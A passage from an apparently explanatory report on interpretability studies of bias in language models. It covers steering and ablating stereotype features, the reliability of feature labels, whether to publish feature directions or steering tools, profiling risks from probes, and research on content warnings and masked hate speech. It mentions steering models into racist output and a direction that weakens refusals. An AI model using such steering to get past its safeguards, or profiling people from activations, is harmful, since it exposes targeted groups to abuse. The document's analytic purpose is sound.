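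For the steering test, the researchers took 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with white names. Adding 40 times $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ in the middle layers turned nearly all of those approvals into denials. Steering in the opposite direction rarely turned a denial into an approval for applicants with Black names. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, steering mostly changed decisions about applicants with Black names instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering made the output incoherent and did not reliably change decisions.

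A multiplier of 40 is very large. The average difference between the two groups was about 1% of the size of the activation, so the researchers were making a change about 40% as large as the activation, which is more than any change of name would cause. As a check, they repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group and got much weaker effects. But the differences within a group were also much smaller, so the same multiplier changed the activation less. Steering in a random direction, with a change as large as in the original experiment, would show whether Gemma 3 starts denying loans whenever its activations are changed that much.

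A test that used only written instructions is better evidence of a practical risk. The researchers had a second model search for underwriting instructions that would widen the gap, then tested the best instructions from each of four searches on 500 new pairs. With the most effective instructions, Gemma 3 approved 37.6% of applicants with white names and 10.0% of those with Black names. With the least effective, it approved 19.6% and 17.8%. None of the instructions mentioned race, but some invited the model to weigh characteristics that can act as proxies for race. A bank could conceivably create a similar gap by accident if it worded its instructions badly.

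The autoencoders did not reveal any of this. Tripathy and Buckmann applied Gemma Scope 2 in four layers and ranked the features by how much their values differed between the groups, after accounting for credit score and other details. None of the highest-ranked features had a racial meaning. The researchers suggest that the information was spread over many features, or that an autoencoder with 16,000 features was too small to isolate it. The information may also have been lost in the reconstruction error, since an autoencoder can lose 1% of an activation and still reconstruct it well. The applications also never stated anyone's race, so a feature for explicit mentions of Black identity would have had little to respond to.

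### Removing stereotype features in several languages

A single striking feature may not be typical, so Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) ablated about 2,500 features, one at a time, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their paper, *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, covers age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, social class and sexual orientation.

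The features were found using questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab on a phone, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. Without more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Llama chose the grandfather in every language except Turkish. When the text added that the grandson was the one struggling, Llama still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

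The researchers kept the features whose values differed most between the stereotyped answer and the alternative. They ablated each one and measured the change on a separate stereotype test in English, Spanish and Dutch, where a negative change means less bias.

| Autoencoders | Model | Features ablated | Average change in bias | Tests with a significant reduction | Features with a stable effect across languages |
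|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 535 | −0.055 | 9.6% | 18% |
| Llama-Multi | Llama 3.1 8B | 499 | +0.0002 | 1.8% | 7% |
| Gemma-Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 744 | −0.016 | 3.1% | 6% |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3 8B | 702 | −0.0008 | 4.3% | 6% |

Most of these effects are small. At the usual 5% threshold, about 2.5% of tests would show a significant reduction by chance, so only the Llama-Scope result stands out clearly. But Llama-Multi, another set of autoencoders for the same model, has an average effect of almost exactly zero. A laboratory could therefore reach opposite conclusions about one model depending on which autoencoders it used.

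The design of the autoencoders may explain much of this difference. Llama-Scope uses 50 features at a time, while Llama-Multi uses about 10,800 of its 32,768 and Qwen-Multi about 26,900. Removing one feature out of thousands is unlikely to change an answer, so the weak results for Llama-Multi and Qwen-Multi are poor evidence that the models lack stereotyped associations.

The labels usually identified a feature's subject correctly, but they were a poor guide to how ablating the feature would affect bias. Of 139 labelled Llama-Scope features, 123 matched the social category for which the researchers had selected them. Ablating features selected for disability increased bias by an average of 0.280 in Llama-Scope and reduced it by 0.090 in Gemma-Scope. A feature that is active on a stereotype may help keep the model from relying on it, in which case deleting the feature would increase bias.

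The researchers counted an effect as stable if its spread across languages, divided by its average size, was below 0.5. A feature that changed bias by −0.08, −0.10 and −0.12 in the three languages would score about 0.2 and pass, while one that changed it by −0.20, 0 and +0.05 would fail. Between 6% and 18% of features passed, but none passed the same test across social categories. A laboratory that tests a feature only in English, or only on gender, should limit its claims to that language or category.

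The study also compared the layers where stereotype information is easiest to detect with those where it most affects the answer. Simple classifiers detected it best in the middle layers, but its estimated influence peaked in the last layer, a gap of 36% to 53% of the model's depth. Part of this gap comes from how influence is measured, since the last layer's activations determine the answer directly. Still, a classifier's success in a middle layer does not show that the model uses the information there.

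*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) looked for neurons in GPT-2 Small that were more active on stereotyped words than on opposite or unrelated ones. It similarly found that ablating them had minimal effect on how likely the model was to produce stereotypes. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure bias purely from internal associations, for example by checking whether the pattern for "doctor" was closer to "male" than to "female". For Gemma 2 9B, the resulting scores agreed well with four tests of the model's outputs, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.94. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations with the same tests ranged from 1.00 to −0.94, so on one test, stronger bias in the internal associations mostly went with weaker bias in the outputs.

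### How far steering can be trusted

Two years earlier, Anthropic had found in its own model that a feature's effects could differ from what its label suggested. For *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), its researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics and gave it standard tests. Steering factors between −5 and 5 left the model's general knowledge mostly intact, but stronger steering damaged it. Within that range, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10%, perhaps because steering made the model focus more on gender. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily activate in text about age.

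The political results were just as hard to predict from the labels. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The feature about immigration increased those answers by only 3.9%. Anthropic explained that it had identified features by the text that activates them, and that their effect on the output is not guaranteed to match.

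The study also found that turning up a feature for multiple perspectives reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without a noticeable loss of accuracy. These figures came from multiple-choice questions with ten sampled answers each, so small differences may be noise. Improvements on one test may also fail to carry over to another. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues tuned steering directions on BBQ, the main bias test that Anthropic had used, and improved scores by 12.8% on BBQ and 1% on another test, StereoSet.

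Ronge and colleagues examined steering more closely and reproduced Anthropic's basic findings in Llama 3.1. For example, a coffee feature worked as its label suggested in English, German and Japanese. But small changes in steering strength could produce odd results. When they asked the model for its favourite sport, steering with a tennis feature at a strength of 1 changed the answer from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at 5, tea at 6 and faulty grammar at 8. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee" but behaved differently.

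These examples were hand-picked and the paper gives no overall failure rate, so they show that steering can fail in these ways, but not that it usually does. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports better performance than an earlier benchmark had found. It accepts that steering damages a model and that ordinary prompting is hard to beat, but argues that steering is still useful in research for checking that a label is more than an accident of one dataset. This is reasonable if researchers try several steering strengths and report the failures. Ronge and colleagues add that companies have a special duty to report comprehensively on closed models, because outsiders cannot check whether they chose only their best examples.

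### False alarms and false reassurance

In the Gemma experiment, the 80-percentage-point increase in the model's likelihood of calling a patient belligerent came from steering. A laboratory would therefore be wrong to cite the experiment as evidence that the model is 80 points more likely to call a patient belligerent if the patient is Black. It would also be wrong to present the abuse that Claude produced under extreme steering as its ordinary behaviour. To avoid a false alarm, a laboratory should report the effect of steering separately from the effect of changing a patient's race in ordinary text, and say whether ablating the feature made any difference.

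An accurate statement can also give false reassurance. A developer could truthfully report that Gemma 3 approved Black and white applicants at the same rate and that autoencoders found no race feature. A bank might then deploy the model with its own instructions, and the approval rates could differ widely. The developer would need to say which instructions it had tested and how large a bias its test could have missed.

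An experiment can also give false reassurance by missing a real effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a check on a toy model in which the direction found for a feature pointed opposite to the feature itself. Steering "up" therefore pushed the model the wrong way, into a range where its output could not fall any further, and the measured effect was exactly zero. Steering in the other direction would have shown that the feature did affect the output. A laboratory that finds no effect from a slur or stereotype feature should steer in both directions before it reports that the feature is harmless.

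Outsiders can change a name or a stated race in a prompt to a closed model and compare the answers, but only the laboratory can test whether a particular feature causes any difference.

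## Whether publication helps people misuse a model

The tools that let outside auditors test whether a feature contributes to unfair treatment also let other people push the model towards racist text, so a laboratory has to compare what each group would gain.

### How research helps attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a framework for this comparison in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote it in response to a dispute over OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, which the company feared people would use to mass-produce fake news. In their framework, attackers are people who would use published research to do harm, and defenders would use it to prevent harm.

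Publication helps attackers less if they would have worked out the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another, or if they couldn't use it. An idea in a paper may take years of training to apply, while working code may take almost none. Some defensive research helps attackers directly, as when a detector's design shows them how to avoid it.

Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the research but not to have discovered it. Suppose 1,000 people want to steer an open-weight model towards hateful text. Of these, 700 can't run a model, 250 can run one and use a ready-made direction, and 50 could find the direction themselves. Publishing the direction helps at most 250 people. If 200 of those 250 can already get equally hateful text by writing a prompt, it helps only the other 50.

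How much publication helps defenders also depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many people will work on it, whether a good solution exists and how much effort it takes to spread. Defenders would gain almost nothing from a warning that models trained on the internet have learned slurs, because this is widely known, but they could benefit from learning that a particular model treats two groups of patients differently.

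Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that other researchers have already published most of the same knowledge or soon will. They argue that researchers should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Interpretability papers often rely on a version of this excuse. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) acknowledges that people could use interpretability tools to "infer sensitive attributes", then states that its own method does not amplify the risk. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) likewise identifies no direct risks beyond those of existing methods. Both statements are plausible, but many papers that each add almost no risk can together make it routine to extract sensitive concepts from a model.

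The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of openness, so it can't settle by itself whether to publish. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending it to unintended harm, such as racist output from a text generator. That extension matters for stereotyped associations, because a bank that deploys a biased model without testing it is careless rather than malicious, and a published warning would probably help it.

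### Why stereotypes are not like software bugs

People who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker, wait for a patch and then publish. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. In the GPT-2 dispute, several researchers cited this practice to argue for openness. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, and one of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the one month that is common for software.

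Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison with software flaws is misleading because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Flaws in locks can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

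Automatic detection is only a partial remedy for misuse. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news, used a detector to filter out the articles it recognised as machine-written, and found the remaining ones harder to detect.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, points to another difference. A software flaw has an obvious owner whom a researcher can warn, but it is unclear whom to warn about something like realistic fake video. A stereotype inside a particular model is closer to a software flaw in this respect, because the researcher can warn the model's developer. But the developer may have no patch to offer, since ablation barely reduced the bias in Ahsan and Wallace's tests on real hospital notes. If the developer does retrain an open-weight model, the copies people have already downloaded stay the same.

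### A label, a direction and a steering tool

If a laboratory publishes the label "Racist claims about crime" for a feature in a closed model, someone who wants hateful text gains almost nothing. They can't access the model's activations, and they could already have guessed that it had learned about racism. An auditor can use the label to test the topic by changing names in prompts, and to ask the company a specific question. Other developers learn what to look for in their own models. These benefits are modest, particularly because the label may be wrong, but they outweigh the risk, which is close to zero.

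A published direction is more useful to both researchers and attackers when the model's weights are open. But an attacker with the skill to use it can already prompt or retrain the model, and could probably find a similar direction without help. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) used about 3,000 short prompts to find directions for a user's gender, race and social class in four open-weight models. There is no obvious reason why a direction for hate speech would be harder to find. Strong steering also tends to damage a model's writing, so a published direction mainly saves an attacker effort.

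Auditors could find their own direction for an ablation test, but a published one lets several teams test the same direction and check each other's results. Companies that build on the model can also use the published direction to monitor the model's output. For an ordinary slur feature, these benefits seem larger than the added risk, although the laboratory can't undo publication.

That conclusion could change with the severity of the potential harm. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the greater the harm, the more a disclosure matters, for good or ill. A direction that mainly weakens refusals could make a model more likely to answer requests about weapons as well as requests for insults, so a laboratory should not release it merely because releasing a slur feature seemed safe.

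A hosted steering tool requires the least skill. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "script kiddie" case, in which someone with little expertise uses ready-made attack code. A web page with a slider would let the 700 people in the earlier example who can't run a model steer one. They wouldn't gain much, since anyone can write a racist paragraph by hand. The tool would be more useful to someone who wanted thousands of different paragraphs for a harassment campaign, but the company can limit how much each visitor generates. A more likely problem is that people will share a screenshot of steered abuse as if it were the model's normal output.

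The tool's main benefit is that people who don't program, such as journalists, sociologists and members of the affected groups, can examine the model themselves. Goodfire's approach of removing harmful features and offering them on request greatly reduces that benefit. Partnership on AI also warns that anyone can claim to be a researcher, and that checking this takes resources and may lead to accusations of gatekeeping.

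### Profiling people

A direction for religion or sexual orientation doesn't make a model write abuse, but someone could use it to sort people. They would run each person's messages through an open-weight model and calculate a score from the activation $\mathbf{x}$ and the direction $\mathbf{d}$:

$$s = \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

A high score would suggest that the person belongs to the group. The calculation takes so little computing power that someone could repeat it for thousands of people, who would have no way of knowing.

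Whether a published direction makes this easier depends on how much the activations add to the text itself. The Harvard researchers who built the dashboard that shows users what a chatbot assumes about them used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a model's activations. Their probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the wording of the same conversations, without any language model, and they were 92% to 98% accurate. Garg measures what share of the remaining room for improvement a probe achieves:

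$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{text accuracy}}{1 - \text{text accuracy}}$$

For gender, the probe scored 0.94 and the text classifier 0.92, so $U$ is 0.02/0.08, or about a quarter. For education, the text classifier did slightly better, so $U$ is negative. Garg warns against reading much into these values because there was so little room for improvement. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with known attributes, and the wording revealed those attributes. The result shows that a profiler would not have needed Llama's internal picture of its user for these conversations, though Llama may still have one.

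*Language Models Model Us* also suggests that profiling people does not require access to a model's internals. It reports that GPT-3.5 accurately inferred essay writers' demographic details from the text alone. Inferring such details from real conversations is harder. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Kimi identified users' gender correctly 58.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for always guessing the most common answer. For age, it scored 50.5%, below the 52.8% from such guessing. Probes on two other models, Gemma and Llama, mostly beat this baseline in some of the later layers. Because the models differ, this is only weak evidence that activations contain information a model would not give when asked.

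Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found much clearer signals, although they used invented prompts and only two categories for each attribute. Given one surname common among Black Americans and one common among white Americans, their probe for Mistral's model Magistral ranked the pair correctly about 98% of the time. They also found that GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". But when its stored notes mentioned a sport associated with men and it had to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one, it chose the male job about 83% of the time. A model's refusal to discuss gender is therefore poor evidence that gender doesn't affect its answers.

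Withholding a direction for a common attribute would protect few people. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status each needed between 442 and 1,282 example introductions. Publishing a direction for sexual orientation or a minority religion might help a profiler more, because reliable examples are harder to collect when people have reason to hide the attribute. Data protection law restricts such profiling in some places, but the law would be difficult to enforce against someone running a downloaded model at home.

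Developers can use the same information to reduce bias. *LatentQA* (2024) describes a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Its developers also used it to reduce stereotyped output. A company could presumably use a similar system to ask what a chatbot had inferred about a customer's health or religion.

### The sexual-orientation study

A claim that a computer can detect a sensitive category can do harm even if the detection works badly. In a 2018 paper, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski claimed that a neural network could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces more accurately than people could. According to *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* (2019), they used 14,438 facial images and used information from Facebook to identify 6,076 of them as showing gay people. A face-recognition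 network converted each face into 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about orientation than the human brain can perceive, and suggested that prenatal hormones might explain it.

They defended publication as a warning. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) quotes their argument that silence "could deprive individuals of the chance to take preventive measures" and policymakers of the chance to legislate. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this argument assumes that defenders have an effective solution. But people can't easily change their faces or remove every photograph of themselves from the internet, and a new law would not protect people threatened by their own government.

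Critics also disputed what the network had detected. *Facing Identity* (2024) describes how Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov traced the reasoning behind such studies to physiognomy, the racist pseudoscience of reading character from faces. It argues that facial recognition has renewed the belief that a face can reveal sexuality or criminality. John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) also calls physiognomy a pseudoscience, but finds that machine-learning models could predict sexual orientation from facial images. Leuner published only aggregate results and did not name the sources of the photographs, which is one way to report a sensitive finding without exposing the people in the data.

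Even an accurate classifier would mislabel many people. About 42% of the images in the original study showed people identified as gay. If a classifier were right about 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people, about 87% of the people it labelled gay in a sample with that proportion would be gay. Among 1,000 members of the public, of whom 50 were gay, it would correctly label 45 people as gay and wrongly label 95 as gay, so only about a third of those labels would be right. An employer or official who had read about the technology might still believe all of them.

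Laboratories face a similar problem when they label a feature "sexual orientation". Readers may assume that the model can tell who is gay, when it may recognise only symbols such as the Pride flag, as CLIP seemed to. This distinction can be difficult to draw in newer systems. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) points out that a model may refuse to guess a person's orientation from a photograph but agree to edit the face to "look gay". The edit shows that the model has learned a stereotype of how gay people look, not that it can identify them.

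### The debate over publishing interpretability research

In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked a related question in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They were mainly concerned that a better understanding of neural networks would help companies build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Two papers on improving models had already cited Anthropic's research on induction heads as a core motivation. Induction heads are parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in a text.

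Hobbhahn and Chan also saw strong reasons to publish. More people can build on public work, newcomers can enter the field, and researchers take more care when others will check their results. They recommended publishing most work widely, but showing the riskiest findings only to a small trusted group at first. In an earlier post, *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Hobbhahn argued that a good interpretability tool improves safety immediately, whereas a company would need to do further work to make a model more capable with it.

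The researchers they invited to comment disagreed:

- Richard, who gave only his first name, thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost everything.
- Neel Nanda opposed secrecy and thought the choice of research mattered more than rules about publishing it.
- Stephen Casper, a co-author of the study that challenged the "exchange rates" between lives, argued that researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish.
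- Nate Soares would ideally have created a large research community that shared results internally but not with the rest of the world.

The concern about faster AI progress has since gained some support. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention, which models use to relate words to one another, with many fundamental improvements. But the concern hardly applies to offensive concepts, since a list of slur features would hardly help a competitor build a more capable model. Casper's advice doesn't suit offensive concepts well either. If a laboratory avoided looking for stereotypes because the results might be awkward to publish, the stereotypes would still affect users.

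Other arguments do apply here, including that anything published on the internet is hard to withdraw. Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that even if five minor publications cause no harm, a major one still might. They worried, too, that developers might train models to pass published safety tests without fixing the underlying problem. Similarly, a developer that knew which features auditors examined could suppress those features and leave the bias in place.

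Their suggestion that probing is relatively safe is wrong for sensitive categories, because a probe for religion or sexual orientation is what a profiler would want. They reasoned that detecting something inside a model rarely leads to a more powerful one. A laboratory that judged risk only by its effect on AI progress would therefore release such a probe without much thought.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

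Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) named the prediction of sexual orientation from faces as an example of research that had drawn significant criticism. The table applies the white paper's six recommendations to features inside models.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Possible use for offensive or sensitive features |
|---|---|---|
| Report the work's contribution, motivation, likely consequences and computing needs | Researchers | State what a released direction adds to existing tools, and how cheaply others could reproduce it |
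| Make discussion of consequences a normal part of research | Researchers | Discuss labels with social scientists and members of the groups they name |
| Review consequences early | Research leaders | Decide how to handle probes for religion or orientation before training them |
| Commend people who identify risks | Research leaders | Credit a team for finding a stereotype in the company's own model |
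| Assess how well papers discuss consequences | Conferences and journals | Ask whether the researchers considered profiling as well as offensive text |
| Review high-risk papers separately | Conferences and journals | Consider delaying or withholding a tool that identifies members of a persecuted group |

The advice to praise people who find risks may matter most inside a company, where employees can fear that an offensive finding will embarrass their employer. Partnership on AI expects openness about such problems to increase trust in organisations that handle them in good faith. This is plausible, but the white paper includes no measurements to support it.

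The white paper also advises researchers to focus on what their own work adds, which conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a policy for the whole field. It partly resolves the conflict by noting that a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point and leaving such cases to the separate review. Considering only the added risk is probably enough for a slur feature, but for a tool that detects sexual orientation it is better to ask what policy the whole field should follow, because each small gain in accuracy or ease of use could look harmless in isolation.

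Partnership on AI has also warned that a company might present a restrictive release policy as social responsibility when its real aim is to protect intellectual property. If a laboratory withheld feature directions and gave only "safety" as its reason, outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive it had. The two recommendations for conferences and journals wouldn't help, because laboratories can publish findings and release feature files on their own websites without outside review.

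## Studies of content warnings, masked words and blurred text

Racist passages on a feature page can upset readers. To limit this, OpenAI put content notes in its article on CLIP, and Anthropic kept the examples for Claude's hateful features behind links. Researchers in psychology and computing have tested similar methods on films, photographs and news comments. They found little evidence that warnings make disturbing material easier to bear, but a brief description of what is hidden seems to help people decide whether to look.

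### Who can be harmed

Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, wrote guidelines for researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language. They identify three groups at risk:

- **People described in the text.** A paper that repeats a stereotype without comment may entrench it, and researchers from other backgrounds can start to treat abuse as abstract data.
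- **People who work with the text.** Repeated exposure can cause vicarious trauma in annotators, engineers and researchers. One task on the list, naming a topic by reading its most representative documents, is much like labelling a feature from its top examples.
- **Readers and reviewers.** They may find the examples distressing, or mistake a quotation for the authors' own opinion.

Kirk and colleagues also distinguish harmful text that researchers look for from harmful text they come across while doing something else, when they are less likely to be prepared. A visitor who presses the random-feature button on a public browser would come across such text in the second way.

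They write that it is safest to print no harmful examples, but that some arguments need them. Authors who include examples should put a clear warning at least a page before the first one, print as few as possible, and format them so that readers don't mistake them for the authors' own words. Grey type makes an example less prominent, and placeholders such as IDENTITY and SLUR keep the structure of a sentence without repeating the abuse. Authors should also correct false claims, say where the text came from, and remove usernames. They should report what they did under each heading of a checklist called HARMCHECK.

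In one of Kirk and colleagues' own examples, a study of hateful emoji, researchers replaced the first vowel of each slur with an asterisk but could not mask an emoji without covering the whole character. Kirk and colleagues also warn that masking may hinder annotators, who need to see what they are judging. It may hinder people checking feature labels for the same reason.

The choice of what to mask depends partly on who makes it. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which men and political conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did, and they argue that people who receive abuse should lead in defining harm. A laboratory team with no members from the groups named in its feature list could easily misjudge which examples need care.

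### What warnings do

Kirk and colleagues knew of evidence that warnings might themselves do harm, but judged that the benefits probably outweighed the risks. A year later Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined the results of 12 studies. Most of these randomly assigned people to see a warning or no warning before disturbing material. The usual measure of the difference is

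$$d = \frac{\text{average with warning} - \text{average without warning}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The effect sizes below come from the 2022 preprint, as summarized in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* on the Australian website Life in Mind. The numbers of studies come from *Caution*, an Association for Psychological Science article on the published version.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect ($d$) | Confidence interval |
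|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

If anxiety scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 means the average person who saw a warning was more anxious before seeing the material than about 67% of those who saw no warning. For distress afterwards, the figure is 51%, close to the 50% expected if warnings had no effect. The published abstract describes the findings on avoidance as mixed, because warnings sometimes made people more likely to look. In one study described in the British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?*, people choosing between articles were more likely to pick those with warnings.

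These results apply only loosely to a laboratory's content note. According to The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a commentary by three researchers who work on young people's online safety, the meta-analysis included only warnings that the material might stir up memories or emotions connected with past experiences, and excluded general notices such as film ratings. OpenAI's notes on CLIP warn that the discussion may disturb some readers, which falls somewhere between these two types. The studies also mostly tested Western adults in a single session, so they provide little evidence about someone who reads hateful passages every week for a year. They also did not measure whether a notice stops readers from thinking that the authors endorse what they quote, which may be the best reason for a laboratory to include one.

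Later studies have not shown that warnings protect people. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) reports on 261 people aged 17 to 25 who kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning chose to view the material anyway, mostly out of curiosity, and people with more symptoms of trauma, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so it can't show that the warnings made the material more tempting.

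The wording of a warning may matter more than its presence. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes an experiment in which 143 adults watched a 12-minute film of physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident. One group first read a detailed warning about the violence and the reactions it might cause, a second read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw just an age restriction. Anxiety was similar in all three groups, but over the next three days the people who had read the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than those who had read the detailed one.

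Summarizing this and a second study in *How to Design a Trigger Warning*, Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues (2026) conclude that warnings work best when they name the content and the likely reactions. In the film experiment, participants who saw the warnings also reported feeling respected, but so did those who saw only the age restriction, so that feeling can't be attributed to the warnings.

### Blurred images and a button to reveal them

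Instagram covers some photographs with a blurred screen, a short warning and a button to see the picture. Of the designs that have been tested, this is the closest to a feature page that hides its examples until the reader clicks.

Most people choose to uncover screened images. In the first experiment of *A nervous wait* (2023), 263 American adults spent five minutes on an imitation Instagram feed in which screens covered the unpleasant photographs. On average, participants uncovered 71% of these photographs, and just over half of participants uncovered every one they came across. Anxiety rose by similar amounts in those who uncovered everything and those who did not. Two further experiments, including one with screens that participants could not remove, suggested that the screens themselves made people anxious and did not soften the effect of the pictures. In *To look or not to look*, Simister,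 Bridgland and Takarangi (2024) found no sign that people with higher rates of depression were more likely to leave the screens in place.

Simister's doctoral thesis, *Beyond the blur* (2024), reports that people uncovered pictures least often when the screen said what was underneath. Their main reason for clicking was to find out what the picture was, and a description partly tells them. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) did not find that brief descriptions made people feel worse, although detailed ones made them more anxious. This seems to conflict with the film experiment, where the detailed warning did better than the vague one, but the materials were very different, and a detailed warning before one film is not the same as a detailed description on every picture in a feed. Neither result supports a notice that says only that something is sensitive.

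A feature label can serve as the brief description. Anthropic's appendix shows the labels first, so it is closer to the version with a description, which worked, than to Instagram's ordinary screen.

### HateBuffer

Blurring works on a picture because the shock is in the image, but hateful text does harm mostly through its meaning, so software has to change the words. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to do this in *HateBuffer*, with 80 people in South Korea, 11 of whom had experience as online moderators. Each person decided whether to keep or delete each of 100 reader comments for a fictional news site, 50 of them hateful.

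The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 20. The control group saw the original comments, with the target (such as "women") and the offensive phrase marked. The second group saw a grey box over the target. The third saw the target but read a milder paraphrase of the offensive phrase, written by GPT-4o and checked by the researchers. The fourth saw both changes and could click to reveal the original words.

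| Group | Mood before | Mood after | Fatigue after | Hateful comments deleted | Correct decisions | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 12.00 | 1.95 | 9.05 | 62% | 79% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 10.65 | 2.70 | 6.20 | 54% | 75% | 18.1 |
| Phrase softened | 10.35 | 0.20 | 8.35 | 67% | 80% | 26.1 |
| Both, with click to reveal | 10.35 | −0.30 | 10.50 | 71% | 79% | 25.2 |

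The mood score runs from −24 to +24, and higher fatigue scores are worse. Everyone felt worse after the task, and the groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount in mood or fatigue. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large benefits, so a small one remains possible.

Park and colleagues describe a slight gain in recall, the share of hateful comments that people deleted, but it was not statistically significant either ($p = 0.173$). The control group deleted 31 of the 50 hateful comments on average, and the group with the reveal button deleted 35.5. Both groups got 79 of 100 decisions right, so the group with the button must also have deleted six or seven harmless comments, compared with about two in the control group. The button apparently made people more inclined to delete comments, rather than better at telling hateful ones from harmless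 ones.

Participants thought more highly of the tool than these measurements would suggest. Three quarters of those who rated the paraphrases agreed that the paraphrases had helped protect their mental wellbeing, and 45% said the same about hidden targets. The reveal buttons did worse on this question, and about half of participants disagreed that they had helped, but 80% to 85% found them helpful for making decisions. All three groups that saw altered comments also rated the hateful ones as less severe, partly because they were reading milder words.

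Park and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases made each comment less hateful but kept people thinking about it for longer, and that guessing the original wording was tiring. A session of about 20 minutes may also be too short to show a benefit that would matter over a working day. Participants may also have been polite about the tool because its designers conducted the interviews. The gap is not unusual in this field. Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024), in *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, found that German students favoured warnings, but their beliefs about the effects did not match the evidence well.

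The interviews showed a more serious problem with masking a feature's examples. When people in the second and third groups reviewed their decisions, they wanted to delete some comments they had kept. Many of these comments used a slur to name their target, and the software had covered the slur or replaced it with a neutral word. People with the reveal button could see such words and act on them.

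### Whether quoting a slur offends

A laboratory that prints a feature's top examples, slurs included, is quoting the slurs rather than calling anyone by them. Philosophers call this mentioning a word rather than using it. For example, someone who writes that "liar" has four letters has not accused anybody of lying. Slurs seem to be different, because they can offend even inside quotation marks.

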